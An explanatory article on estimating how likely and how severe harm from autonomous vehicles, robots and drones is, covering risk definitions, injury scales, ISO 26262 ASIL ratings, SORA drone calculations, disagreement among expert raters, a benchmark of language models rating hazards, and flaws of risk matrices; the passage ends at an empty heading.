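# Impact-based risk assessment of autonomous systems: estimating how likely and how severe harm is in a given setting

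## What impact-based risk assessment estimates

Impact-based risk assessment estimates how often an autonomous system, such as a driverless car, warehouse robot or delivery drone, will hurt someone in a particular setting, and how badly. It uses evidence about outcomes, including crash records, injury reports, collision tests, simulated failures and the ratings of people who know the work. The assessor does not need to know how the system reaches its decisions, which helps when the system runs on a large neural network, because even its makers often cannot explain them.

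"Impact-based" is a descriptive label, not an established term. People in this field also speak of outcome-based evaluation, of a system's safety impact, or of black-box validation, which studies a system only through its inputs and outputs. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an AI safety conference, has a section on "downstream impact assessment", which is much broader and includes the effects of general-purpose AI on jobs, privacy and misinformation. For machines that move among people, the harm assessed is mostly physical injury.

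### Risk as a list of scenarios

The usual starting point is the definition in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), whose examples come largely from nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick argued that asking about the risk of a course of action means asking what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each set of answers forms a triplet of scenario, likelihood and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. They distinguished risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, for example, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in the *Queen Elizabeth*.

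*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) distinguishes three meanings of "how likely". When a situation repeats, likelihood is a frequency. For a one-off, such as a mission to Mars, it is a degree of confidence. When a situation repeats but nobody has counted for long enough to know the frequency, the analyst draws a probability curve over the possible frequencies. Most autonomous systems belong in this third case. A fleet of delivery robots makes much the same trip thousands of times, so a true injury frequency exists, but nobody knows it well in the first months of service.

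To compare one system or setting with another, engineers usually boil the list down to a single figure:

**expected harm per unit of exposure = the sum, over all scenarios, of (frequency of the scenario per unit of exposure × probability of harm if the scenario occurs × severity of that harm)**

Exposure is the opportunity for harm, counted in miles, hours or people within reach. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) calculate risk for cars as essentially the product of exposure, crash probability and severity. They would take the frequency of each scenario from data that vehicles upload as they drive, estimate crash probabilities and consequences in simulation, and add up the results over every scenario the car's makers intend it to handle.

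When adding up risks, an assessor who counts a cyclist on a wet road at night under three separate headings will overstate the total, and one who leaves out some routes to the same injury will understate it. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found such an omission in a worked example in ISO 21448, the standard on harm from driving functions that perform as specified. The example multiplies probabilities along only one chain of events. But ice sliding off a truck can injure the people in the car behind either because the car followed too closely or because it swerved inadequately, and the total should include both chains. Putze and colleagues sum over all known chains and treat the result as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

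Kaplan and Garrick disliked defining risk as "probability times consequence" because it gives a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score if the products match, and they thought these were "clearly not the same thing at all". They preferred a curve showing, for each level of damage, the chance of exceeding it. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, adopts the expected value as its main definition, but with the same reservation that one number cannot show whether the risk comes from many small accidents or a few terrible ones. The single figure seems good enough for comparing machines that cause bruises and the occasional broken wrist, but it is a poor guide where one scenario could kill many people.

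Another objection is that nobody can list every scenario. Critics of nuclear risk studies had raised it by 1981. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category called "other" and treating the fact that nothing in it had happened yet as evidence about its probability. Outcome records have an advantage here because a count of all the injuries in a year includes any that happened that year, even if no analyst foresaw them.

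### How bad: severity scales

Researchers mostly measure injuries to people with the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine maintains. It grades each injury separately, chiefly by its threat to life, as 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) or 6 (maximal, meaning currently untreatable). A graze scores 1 and a broken thigh bone typically scores 3. Researchers often describe a person with several injuries by the highest score, called the maximum AIS or MAIS, so "MAIS 3+" means at least one injury is serious or worse.

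American police use a coarser scale called KABCO. The officer at the scene marks each person K (killed), A (suspected serious injury), B (suspected minor injury), C (possible injury) or O (no apparent injury). KABCO codes exist for nearly every crash that police attend, whereas an AIS score needs medical records. But KABCO is less accurate, because an officer cannot see a ruptured spleen and may overestimate the severity of a scalp wound that bleeds a lot.

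ISO 26262, the main standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, has only three classes of injury, as described in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020): light and moderate injuries (S1), severe and life-threatening injuries with survival probable (S2), and life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain (S3). When there is no patient to examine, an analyst can estimate severity from the physics of the collision. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes doing this with delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision, and the way the vehicles hit each other. Crash statistics then link these to a range of injuries.

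All of these scales are rankings. An AIS 4 injury is not twice as severe as an AIS 2 injury, so an assessor can't simply multiply the raw grades in the formula. The assessor must first convert them into weights, using treatment costs, lost years of life or a sum of money, which requires judging how many sprained wrists equal a death. Some engineers avoid this judgement by keeping the classes separate. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sets a tolerable rate for each severity level, and no type of scenario may cause events of that severity or worse more often than that rate. This makes the values involved more explicit, but it gives no single number for ranking two systems when one causes more bruises and the other more fractures.

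The estimate also depends on what counts as harm, and to whom. ISO 26262 counts only injury to people. Putze and colleagues point out that other safety standards include damage to property. Defence assessments commonly separate the general public from people involved with the system, on the view that bystanders have not agreed to any risk. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that this distinction is less clear when a machine has no direct operator.

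### How much opportunity: exposure and operating conditions

Ten injuries in ten thousand hours of operation is a far worse record than ten in ten million. Regulators' incident files often omit this measure of exposure, so *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats studies that divide outcomes by exposure as stronger comparative evidence than incident reports. Rates per mile can still mislead, because a mile of empty motorway and a mile of city centre at closing time present different opportunities for harm.

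Exposure also has a second meaning, which causes a good deal of confusion. In ISO 26262, it is the probability of encountering a given operational situation, which is closer to the frequency of a scenario in the formula above. The standard grades it in steps up to E4. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, includes a simple rule-based method for comparison that starts every urban-road and highway scenario at E4 and every parking scenario at E3. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* allows exposure to be stated as a rate (once per hour for a typical vehicle) or as a share of driving time (about 1%).

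The operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that a system's makers designed it for. It determines which scenarios enter the sum. For city driving, *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) lists night scenes, pedestrians half hidden behind vehicles, dense crowds and glare among the conditions that may matter. How reliable a system has to be also depends on the domain. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) sets a minimum average time between accidents of a given severity, then divides the average time between pedestrians by that minimum to get the highest tolerable probability of an impact per pedestrian. If the minimum is a million hours, this probability is one in a million on a road where a pedestrian appears every hour, and one in a thousand where a pedestrian appears every thousand hours.

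The system can also change its own exposure. An automated car whose route planner favours motorways will spend more time behind trucks, as Putze and colleagues observe, so scenario frequencies from human drivers may not apply to it.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes extending the operational design domain from cars to AI systems generally. She argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model while its makers leave its intended conditions of use undefined, because the number of possible applications, and so of scenarios, is unlimited. Without a defined setting, the formula has no list of scenarios to sum over.

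### Impact and mechanism

Impact-based risk assessment estimates how much harm results when people use a system in a given setting. Mechanism-based assessment instead examines how the system works to determine how it could fail, using fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of component failures), formal proof, or interpretability research on what a neural network computes.

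*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains the trade-off between white-box and black-box methods. White-box methods use knowledge of a system's internals and can prove that a failure is impossible. But a proof has to cover every possible execution, and although researchers have verified properties of small neural networks, networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. Black-box methods only sample inputs and observe the outputs. They work on far more systems, but they give growing confidence instead of proof. One task in the survey is to estimate the probability that a system will break a stated safety rule, given a model of the disturbances in its environment. This estimate covers roughly the first two factors of the formula but not severity.

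A separate argument against reusing older mechanism-based tools, such as fault trees, is that they were developed for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates engineers have measured. Khlaaf argues that software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and can be removed only by changing it. A table of component failure rates therefore reveals little about a machine-learning system. She proposes a broader analysis of hazards at the level of the whole system, rather than just a count of outcomes. Counting outcomes can also miss systematic faults, because a fault appears in the count only if the setting happens to trigger it.

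The two approaches complement each other in practice. Understanding the mechanism can help people explain an injury, find a possible repair and anticipate a failure that has never occurred, but it seldom gives the number of people hurt per million miles. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can draw on both.

Impact-based risk assessment combines elements of two established categories of AI evaluation. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) sorts more than 125 papers into six paradigms. Benchmarking compares systems on standard tasks. "Evals" test for dangerous behaviour, often by trying to provoke it. Construct-oriented work measures underlying abilities, and exploratory work tests hypotheses about how a system behaves. Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which includes work on autonomous driving, seeks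 guarantees about worst cases and borrows from formal software verification. Real-world impact studies measure what happens after deployment, mostly through trials of people working with an AI assistant. Impact-based risk assessment covers the same kinds of machines as the driving work in TEVV, but addresses the effects of deployment, as impact studies do. The survey includes 10 TEVV papers and 4 impact studies, compared with 72 benchmarking papers. It excludes interpretability because it defines evaluation as the study of a system's behaviour rather than its inner workings.

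### One robot in two places

The same event can do different damage in different circumstances. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) gives the example of an airbag that goes off without cause. It shocks whoever is in the car, and if a human is driving, it also distracts the driver. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for grading the actions of AI agents, similarly separates how harmful a leak is in itself from its scale. It treats leaked passwords as equally harmful in themselves whether they go to one person or a thousand, but the scale differs.

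In this example, a delivery robot weighs 40 kilograms loaded and moves at walking pace. It works for a month in a warehouse aisle and then, with the same hardware and software, on the pavement outside a primary school. Every figure in the table is invented for illustration. The severity weights are relative to a bruise on an adult, which has a weight of 1.

| Setting | Scenario | Times per 1,000 hours | Probability of harm each time | Severity weight | Expected harm per 1,000 hours |
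|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse aisle | A worker steps into the robot's path | 200 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Warehouse aisle | A forklift brakes hard to avoid the robot | 50 | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.1 |
| School pavement | A child or parent steps into the robot's path | 5,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 10 |
| School pavement | A child steps into the road to get round the robot | 100 | 0.0001 | 100 | 1 |

The total is 0.2 in the warehouse and 11 outside the school, which is 55 times as high. An engineer who inspected the brakes, sensors and code would write the same report in both places. The totals differ because people cross the robot's path 25 times as often outside the school, children are less predictable than trained staff, and a knock that bruises an adult's shin can make a small child fall. The school total also includes the scenario in the last row, which has no counterpart in the warehouse and in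 which the robot touches nobody.

How much the risk differs between settings depends on the denominator. The risk from people stepping into the robot's path is 100 times higher at the school per hour, but only 4 times higher per encounter (0.002 against 0.0005). A parent deciding whether to object to the robot wants the per-hour figure, while an engineer wondering how well it copes with children wants the per-encounter figure.

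The total also depends on the weights. Raising the weight for a child hit by a car from 100 to 1,000 increases the school total from 11 to 20. Half of the new total comes from an event with an estimated rate of once in 100,000 hours, so a month of trouble-free operation would provide almost no evidence about that half.

The operator can also lower the risk without changing the robot, by narrowing its conditions of use. Suppose that 80% of each kind of encounter at the school happens in one hour of an eight-hour day, when children arrive and leave. Keeping the robot indoors for that hour reduces the expected harm from 11 to about 2.5 per 1,000 hours of operation.

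Real figures for such a table come from several kinds of evidence. Expert ratings can supply rough values for every column before the robot has run. Collision experiments show how likely and how severe an injury is at a given speed or force, while simulation estimates how often a scenario ends in contact. Operating records, such as the crash counts of driverless fleets, measure the rate of harm directly once they cover enough hours. Investigations of single incidents mostly identify new scenarios to add to the table.

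## Ratings and calculations made before deployment

A machine that has not entered service has no injury record, so its assessors start from judgement. Engineers who build cars and factory robots sort each factor of the risk formula into classes, such as "light injury" or "happens on almost every drive", and look up the combined result in a table. Drone regulators multiply rough numbers to get expected deaths per flight hour. A small team can apply either method at a desk, without operating data. The results mainly determine how much testing the makers must do and how much evidence they must produce, and are much weaker as predictions of harm.

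### Rating hazards under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 requires carmakers to carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) early in design. Engineers first list the ways each vehicle function could go wrong. Brakes, for example, might not engage, might engage without a command, or might engage too weakly. They then pair each malfunction with the situations the vehicle will meet. Each pair is a "hazardous event", so brake failure on the approach to a busy crossing is a separate event from brake failure in an empty car park.

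Every event gets a rating for severity, exposure and controllability. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) describes the classes roughly as follows.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid harm |
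| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening and fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

Exposure means how often the vehicle is in the situation, not how often the brakes fail. Controllability is the share of drivers, or other people at risk, who could still avoid the harm after the brakes failed. To rate severity, a careful team can consult injury curves from crash research, but many ratings are based on the raters' own experience.

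The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Events below A are labelled QM ("quality management") and need only the maker's ordinary quality controls. The standard prints a table of all 36 combinations of the non-zero classes, but adding the three digits is a quicker way to get the same result.

| S + E + C | Result | Number of combinations |
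|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | QM | 18 |
| 7 | ASIL A | 8 |
| 8 | ASIL B | 6 |
| 9 | ASIL C | 3 |
| 10 | ASIL D | 1 |

A zero in any column overrides the sum, and the event then needs no ASIL.

Adding the ratings works because two of the scales, controllability and exposure, are roughly logarithmic. Up to 1% of people fail to avoid harm in a C1 event, up to 10% in a C2 event, and more than 10% in a C3 event. Teams can also rate exposure by share of operating time, where E2 means under 1%, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E4 means more than 10%. One step on either scale is therefore worth about a factor of ten, so adding steps is roughly equivalent to multiplying the underlying probabilities. Severity classes are only rankings, but the table lets one step of severity offset one step of exposure, so it implicitly gives severity a weight.

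The result is still not an estimate of risk, because it leaves out how often the fault occurs. S, E and C describe what would follow if the brakes failed. The ASIL then determines how hard the engineers must work to make that failure rare. For example, Khastgir and colleagues list five methods of testing individual pieces of software. The standard highly recommends two of them at every level, but it highly recommends injecting faults only at ASIL D, and comparing the code with the design model only at C and D. The extra work is expensive, and Khastgir and colleagues think this gives the industry a standing bias towards lower ratings.

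Because the method rates each event separately and never adds events up, a team could get a lower rating without lying, by defining situations more narrowly. "City traffic" is E4, but "city traffic at night, in rain, near a school" might be E2, which lowers the rating of a fatal and uncontrollable event from D to B. If the team splits all of its city driving into slices that narrow, no slice reaches D, even though the shuttle or car spends just as much time in the city. In the formula for expected harm, the slices would still add up to the same total.

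### One brake failure, with and without a driver

The ratings below are for an electric shuttle whose brakes fail to engage. In the depot it moves at walking pace among a few staff, and in the city it travels at 50 km/h among pedestrians. The ratings are illustrative, and another team might defend different ones.

| Setting | S | E | C | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, driver at the controls | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | QM |
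| Depot, no driver | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |
| City, driver at the controls | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| City, no driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |

In the depot, having a driver lowers the rating by two levels, because at walking pace almost anyone can pull the parking brake or steer into a fence before somebody gets hurt. In the city, having a driver doesn't change the rating. Few people could safely stop a shuttle at 50 km/h without its main brakes, so the event gets the highest rating even with a human at the controls.

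A team could easily overlook a more severe event at the depot. At 5 km/h the shuttle may only bruise a worker in the open, but it could kill one standing between its bumper and a concrete loading dock. If workers stand there a few times a year, the event scores S3, E2 and C3 for a driverless shuttle, which again gives ASIL B.

Controllability has no settled meaning when there is no driver. The standard's definition covers "the driver or other persons potentially at risk", so a cyclist who can swerve still counts, and perhaps a passenger who can reach an emergency stop button. But Khastgir and colleagues point out that the argument changes once the driver is no longer a fallback. The cautious convention is to rate everything C3. Rating everything C3 instead of C1 reduces the number of severity and exposure combinations that come out as QM from 9 of 12 to 3.

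Another option is to count the vehicle's own ability to avoid the collision. Khastgir and colleagues drew up rules that set controllability from the available emergency deceleration, the distance to the obstacle, the time left before impact and the vehicle's speed. This seems reasonable when the brakes still work and the fault is in, for example, route planning. It makes little sense for a brake failure, because the rating would count braking ability that the shuttle has just lost. The simple rule-based method in *SAFARI* instead assigns C2 whenever there is no driver. In the depot, that alone would change the B to an A.

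Makers of workplace robots avoid most of this problem because their scheme is based on the person in danger rather than an operator. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, covers how to identify hazards and estimate the risk from each. ISO 13849 provides a "risk graph" for control functions that reduce the risk, such as stopping when someone comes close. The assessor decides whether the likely injury is slight (S1) or serious and normally irreversible (S2), whether people are exposed seldom or briefly (F1) or often or for long periods (F2), and whether getting out of the way is possible (P1) or scarcely possible (P2). Each of the eight combinations has a required performance level, from a to e. A warehouse robot that can crush a foot, works among people all day and moves slowly enough to dodge is S2, F2 and P1, so its stopping function needs level d. A lighter robot that can only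 bruise people needs level b in the same conditions. Each level corresponds to a range of failure rates, and level d means between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million.

### Calculating drone risk with SORA

Drone regulators start from an explicit number. Their method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The current version, 2.5, appears in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The EU's aviation regulator set out the same ten steps in EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The calculation behind the assessment of risk to people on the ground is short:

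**expected deaths per flight hour = rate of loss of control × area struck × population density × chance that a strike kills**

Suppose a drone goes out of control once in 1,000 flight hours and then hits everyone within an area of 10 square metres. Over a low-density suburb with 500 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.005 people on average. If every strike kills, the expected toll is 0.001 × 0.005 deaths per flight hour, or 5 deaths per million flight hours. Over large farms with 5 people per square kilometre, it is 5 deaths per 100 million flight hours.

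JARUS aims for less than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground, to match the danger they already face from crewed aircraft. The calculated risk is five times the target for the suburban flight and one-twentieth of it for the farmland flight, with the same drone and crew. The operator could bring the suburban flight down to the target by losing control only once in 5,000 hours, or by fitting a parachute that makes four out of five strikes survivable. Either change lowers the calculated risk by the same amount, but a parachute is much easier to test.

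The area struck comes from a simple picture of a crash. In EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), a winged drone comes down at 35 degrees and hits anyone whose body is in the way. For a person 1.8 metres tall, this covers the last 2.6 metres of the glide. The width of the strip is the wingspan plus the width of a person. A larger drone also slides along the ground after landing, and the slide counts until the drone's energy falls below 290 joules, which the model treats as non-lethal. For drones up to a metre across, which get no slide, the formula is

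**A = 2rd + ½πr²**

where r is half the wingspan plus 0.3 metres and d is the glide distance. A wingspan of one metre gives about 5.1 square metres.

For everyday use, EASA rounds this area to one value per size band: 6.5 square metres for drones up to 1 metre across, 65 up to 3 metres, 650 up to 8 metres, and so on, with each value ten times the last. Operators can do the full calculation if they think the band's value is too high for their drone. In EASA's example, a drone 3.4 metres across has a calculated area of 62 square metres, so its operator may use the 3-metre band. In comments on EASA's draft, a Swiss industry association complained that lengthening a drone from 1.00 to 1.01 metres made the area jump. The final formulas still have this oddity because they count the slide only for drones longer than 1 metre. For a 5-kilogram drone flying at 25 metres per second, the extra centimetre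 raises the area from about 5.1 to 7.7 square metres. This error is small for a method whose classes are each ten times as wide as the last.

JARUS has operators look up an "intrinsic ground risk class" from 1 to 10. A drone up to a metre across is in class 2 where fewer than 5 people live per square kilometre, class 3 below 50 and class 4 below 500. Each larger size band generally adds one class. Each step up in population density or drone size puts about ten times as many people in the drone's path, so the class is a logarithmic scale, much like the sum of S, E and C for cars. The suburb and the farmland are two classes apart, which matches the hundredfold difference in the calculation.

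An operator can then subtract points for precautions, at roughly one point for every 90% reduction in risk. Flying where most people are indoors or reducing the force of impact is worth one or two points each, and posting observers on the ground is worth one. A final class above 7 puts the flight outside SORA, and the operator may have to certify the drone more like an ordinary aircraft. The method tends to overestimate risk, because the operator must use the population density of the most crowded part of the area at risk and the highest speed the drone can reach. For a flight that crosses one village on a long trip over fields, the result is closer to an upper bound than to the expected harm.

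The rate of loss of control is much harder to determine than the area or the population density. JARUS counts an operation as out of control when no prepared procedure can deal with the situation, or when the outcome "highly relies on providence". A new drone has no record of such events, so SORA assumes a maximum rate for each SAIL (Specific Assurance and Integrity Level), a level from I to VI found by combining the ground class with a class for the risk of hitting other aircraft. Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a paper on file with Estonia's transport authority, gives the assumed rate for level II as less than one loss in a hundred flight hours. At one loss in a hundred hours, if every strike killed, a one-metre drone with an area of 6.5 square metres would meet the target only where there were fewer than about 15 people per square kilometre.

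To justify the assumed rate, the operator shows that it meets up to 17 objectives in areas such as design, maintenance and training. At the lowest level of assurance, the operator declares that it has done the work and hands over the evidence only if the authority asks. Medium assurance typically requires tests or operating data, and at high assurance an outside party checks the claim. So the most important number in the formula often comes from an assumption that good practices produce a low enough rate. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* made this assumption explicit in the version that applied until October 2026. Under that version, an application that follows the method "shall be assumed to meet" the target, while the regulator works with JARUS on updated accident data to check the assumptions behind the target.

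The target covers only deaths, not injuries such as a broken arm. It is also a rate per flight hour, while someone on the ground cares more about the total. If 100 delivery drones each fly 2,000 hours a year over one town and each just meets the target, the expected toll is one death every five years. An authority that reviews each application separately could approve them all without anyone deciding whether the town should accept that risk.

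JARUS has separate targets for mid-air collisions. They allow one per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace, where small private aircraft fly, and one per billion hours where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Transpordiamet's paper assumes that a collision kills everyone on board, 5 people in a private plane or 500 in an airliner. On that assumption, both targets allow 5 deaths per 10 million drone flight hours. This treats the loss of one airliner as equal to the loss of a hundred small planes, the kind of equivalence that Kaplan and Garrick rejected.

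Bass and Weber (2024), in *Toward Risk Frameworks for Autonomous Systems that Take Societal Safety-related Benefits*, object that assessments of this kind count the harm a machine may cause but not the harm it prevents. For example, a drone that inspects a pylon spares a worker the risk of climbing it. They are right that a regulator who ignores this could ban the safer option. But the drone protects the worker and may endanger the people under its flight path, so offsetting one risk against the other is a political choice as well as a calculation. Where there is too little data to estimate likelihood and severity, Bass and Weber suggest comparing the proposed operation with similar ones that people already accept. For a new drone with no flight record, this is probably more honest than guessing a loss rate to one decimal place.

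### Whether raters agree

A rating is informative about a machine only if it depends more on the machine than on who does the rating. Khastgir and colleagues tested this in a workshop with twelve people experienced in automotive safety assessment, eight of whom had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. The vehicle was a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals. Three groups of four rated the same two events, in which the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod brakes for no reason. There were four rounds of rating, and the organisers shuffled the groups after the first and third. For the last two rounds, the groups also had rules for turning speeds and distances into severity and controllability classes.

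In the first round, each of the three groups of specialists gave the collision a different level, from A to C, and the unintended braking a different level, from QM to B. In the second, two groups rated the collision C, which meant the pod needed some of the strictest safety engineering in the industry, and the third rated it QM, which meant ordinary quality control would be enough.

The rules helped less than the researchers had hoped. In the third round, all three groups disagreed again on both events. In the fourth, they still differed by up to two levels on the collision, though all three gave the unintended braking an A. That agreement was partly luck, because one group had rated the severity S2 and the other two S1, and differences in the other ratings cancelled this out. The groups disagreed more about controllability with the rules than without them. The researchers had written no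 rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but exposure ratings for the collision varied more than those for severity or controllability.

The groups attributed the differences to their training, unstated assumptions about the type of collision, and national ideas of what counts as severe or common. Three groups and two events are too few to tell how much experts usually disagree, but the workshop shows that their ratings can differ by three levels for a simple vehicle.

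Better rules might make the groups' ratings agree, and Khastgir and colleagues planned to keep adjusting theirs until they did. But groups that apply a rule perfectly can still all reach the same wrong rating. The organisers told participants not to question whether the rules were valid, and some of the rules look wrong. For example, when a pod with good brakes is moving below 11 km/h and the obstacle is more than 6 metres away, it gets C0 if the collision is one to two seconds away, but the worse rating C1 if the collision is more than two seconds away.

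### Language models as raters

Software that gave the same answer every time would remove one source of disagreement, and engineers have begun to try language models for these ratings. SAFARI, published in September 2026, measures how well the models perform. It contains 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about one malfunction, in which a vehicle produces unrequested drive force. The cases differ in road, weather, speeds, distances and who is nearby. In the first task, a model describes the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. In the second, it rates exposure, severity and controllability, which together determine the ASIL. The model also writes a safety goal and estimates how long the vehicle has to react before the fault causes harm.

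Certified safety engineers provided the reference answers. Two more engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. This does not contradict the workshop result, because the reviewers had shared training, existing answers to check and only one kind of fault to consider, whereas the workshop groups started from scratch.

The researchers tested each of nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 cases using two prompting methods. Both methods included three solved examples, and one also told the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1. It reflects both false alarms and missed cases, and gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. For comparison, the researchers also scored their fixed rules, one of which assigns S3 whenever a pedestrian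 or cyclist is involved.

| Rating | Best model result | Fixed rules | Model results that the rules beat (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 |

The controllability result reflects worst on the models. The rules for rating controllability can only output C0 or C2, so they get every C1 and C3 case wrong, but they still beat most of the models.

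Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them much more likely to give a QM rating to hazards that engineers had rated A, B or C. Across the nine models, the share of these hazards dismissed as QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Accuracy alone can hide this error. One Qwen model reached the highest accuracy of all, 53.3%, when it wrote out its reasoning. Because QM is the most common rating in the data, a model that favours it can score well while missing important hazards.

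SAFARI concludes that the models write plausible hazard descriptions but are weak at classification. "Plausible" seems generous. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly in most runs, but the best score for matching the engineers' account of how the accident unfolds was only 0.2 out of 1. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the shortfall. In one published example, the engineers' answer has the car going downhill, but the scenario as printed does not mention a slope.

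Another example shows how much the rating depends on controllability. A fault occurs while a car is slowing down at 40 km/h, with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated this S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. The model gave the same first two ratings but C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL D. At that speed the car would cover 33 metres in about three seconds, and an alert driver with working brakes needs roughly 20 metres to stop, so the engineers' rating is reasonable, but it relies on the driver. Without a driver, the model's rating would match the cautious convention for driverless vehicles. A benchmark built mostly on the judgement of engineers who rate human-driven cars may be a poor guide to the ratings an autonomous car should get.

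Newer models are already available and may well score higher than these nine. For now, the results support using a model to suggest events that a team has forgotten and having people do the rating.

### Why a rating table can rank risks wrongly

Risk matrices can put risks in the wrong order even when raters agree perfectly. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, in which each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, takes the true risk to be likelihood times severity and proves that such a grid cannot always rank risks correctly.

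A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5, giving low priority to events that are low on both scales and medium priority to events that are high on one. An event at 0.4 on both scales has a risk (likelihood times severity) of 0.16 and gets low priority. An event with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.1 has a risk of only 0.06 but gets medium priority. Finer grids make such errors smaller but don't remove them, because events of equal risk lie along a curve and cells have straight sides, so a curve that separates two priorities must cut through some of the cells.

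A risk matrix makes worse errors when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. In Cox's example, likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, so every event that the matrix rates medium has a smaller risk than every event it rates low. Choosing at random would give better results than using the matrix. Real hazards rarely fit this pattern exactly, but robots and driverless cars tend to cause many bumps and few deaths, which makes the matrix less reliable for them.

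The ISO 26262 table has three factors and near-logarithmic classes, which helps, but its classes are wide enough that the more harmful fault can also get the lower rating. Suppose that two faults are equally common and both can kill. The first is dangerous in a situation that occurs on 400 drives a year, and 12% of people could not avoid the harm, so it is rated E4 and C3 and gets ASIL D. The second is dangerous in a situation that occurs 150 times a year, and 96% of people could not avoid the harm, so it is rated E3 and C3 and gets ASIL C. If each fault were present every time its situation occurred, the first would lead to 48 harmful events a year and the second, despite its lower rating, would lead to 144, three times as many.

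Defenders of ratings can reply that nobody should read them as forecasts. JARUS describes the purpose of SORA as letting operators and authorities allocate their time and resources in proportion to the risk, and an ASIL specifies how carefully to build something. For that purpose, a misplaced boundary between ASIL C and D matters little, since both levels require a great deal of work. This defense is stronger for ISO 26262 than for a company that uses a matrix to divide a fixed safety budget, because under the standard every ASIL C fault gets ASIL C treatment, however many other faults there are. Rating one fault too high therefore takes nothing away from the others.

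This reply only partly answers Cox, who also argued that priorities from a matrix are a poor basis for spending money because they leave out what each remedy costs and how much risk it removes. Accepting the reply also means no longer using ratings as estimates of harm. For random hardware faults, ISO 26262 does give a number for its top level, ASIL D, of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. It has no such number for mistakes in software design, or for a system that works as designed but misjudges what a cyclist will do. Someone who knows only that a driverless car's braking software meets ASIL D therefore can't work out how many people the car will injure per million miles. Observed crash rates can eventually supply that figure, but only after the car is on the road.

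Some rating errors affect the allocation of effort more than others. A fault rated C instead of D loses some of its recommended tests, but a fault rated QM instead of A falls outside the standard's safety requirements altogether. This happened in the second round of the workshop, when one group of experts rated the pod's collision with a pedestrian QM.

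## Experiments on how badly people are hurt

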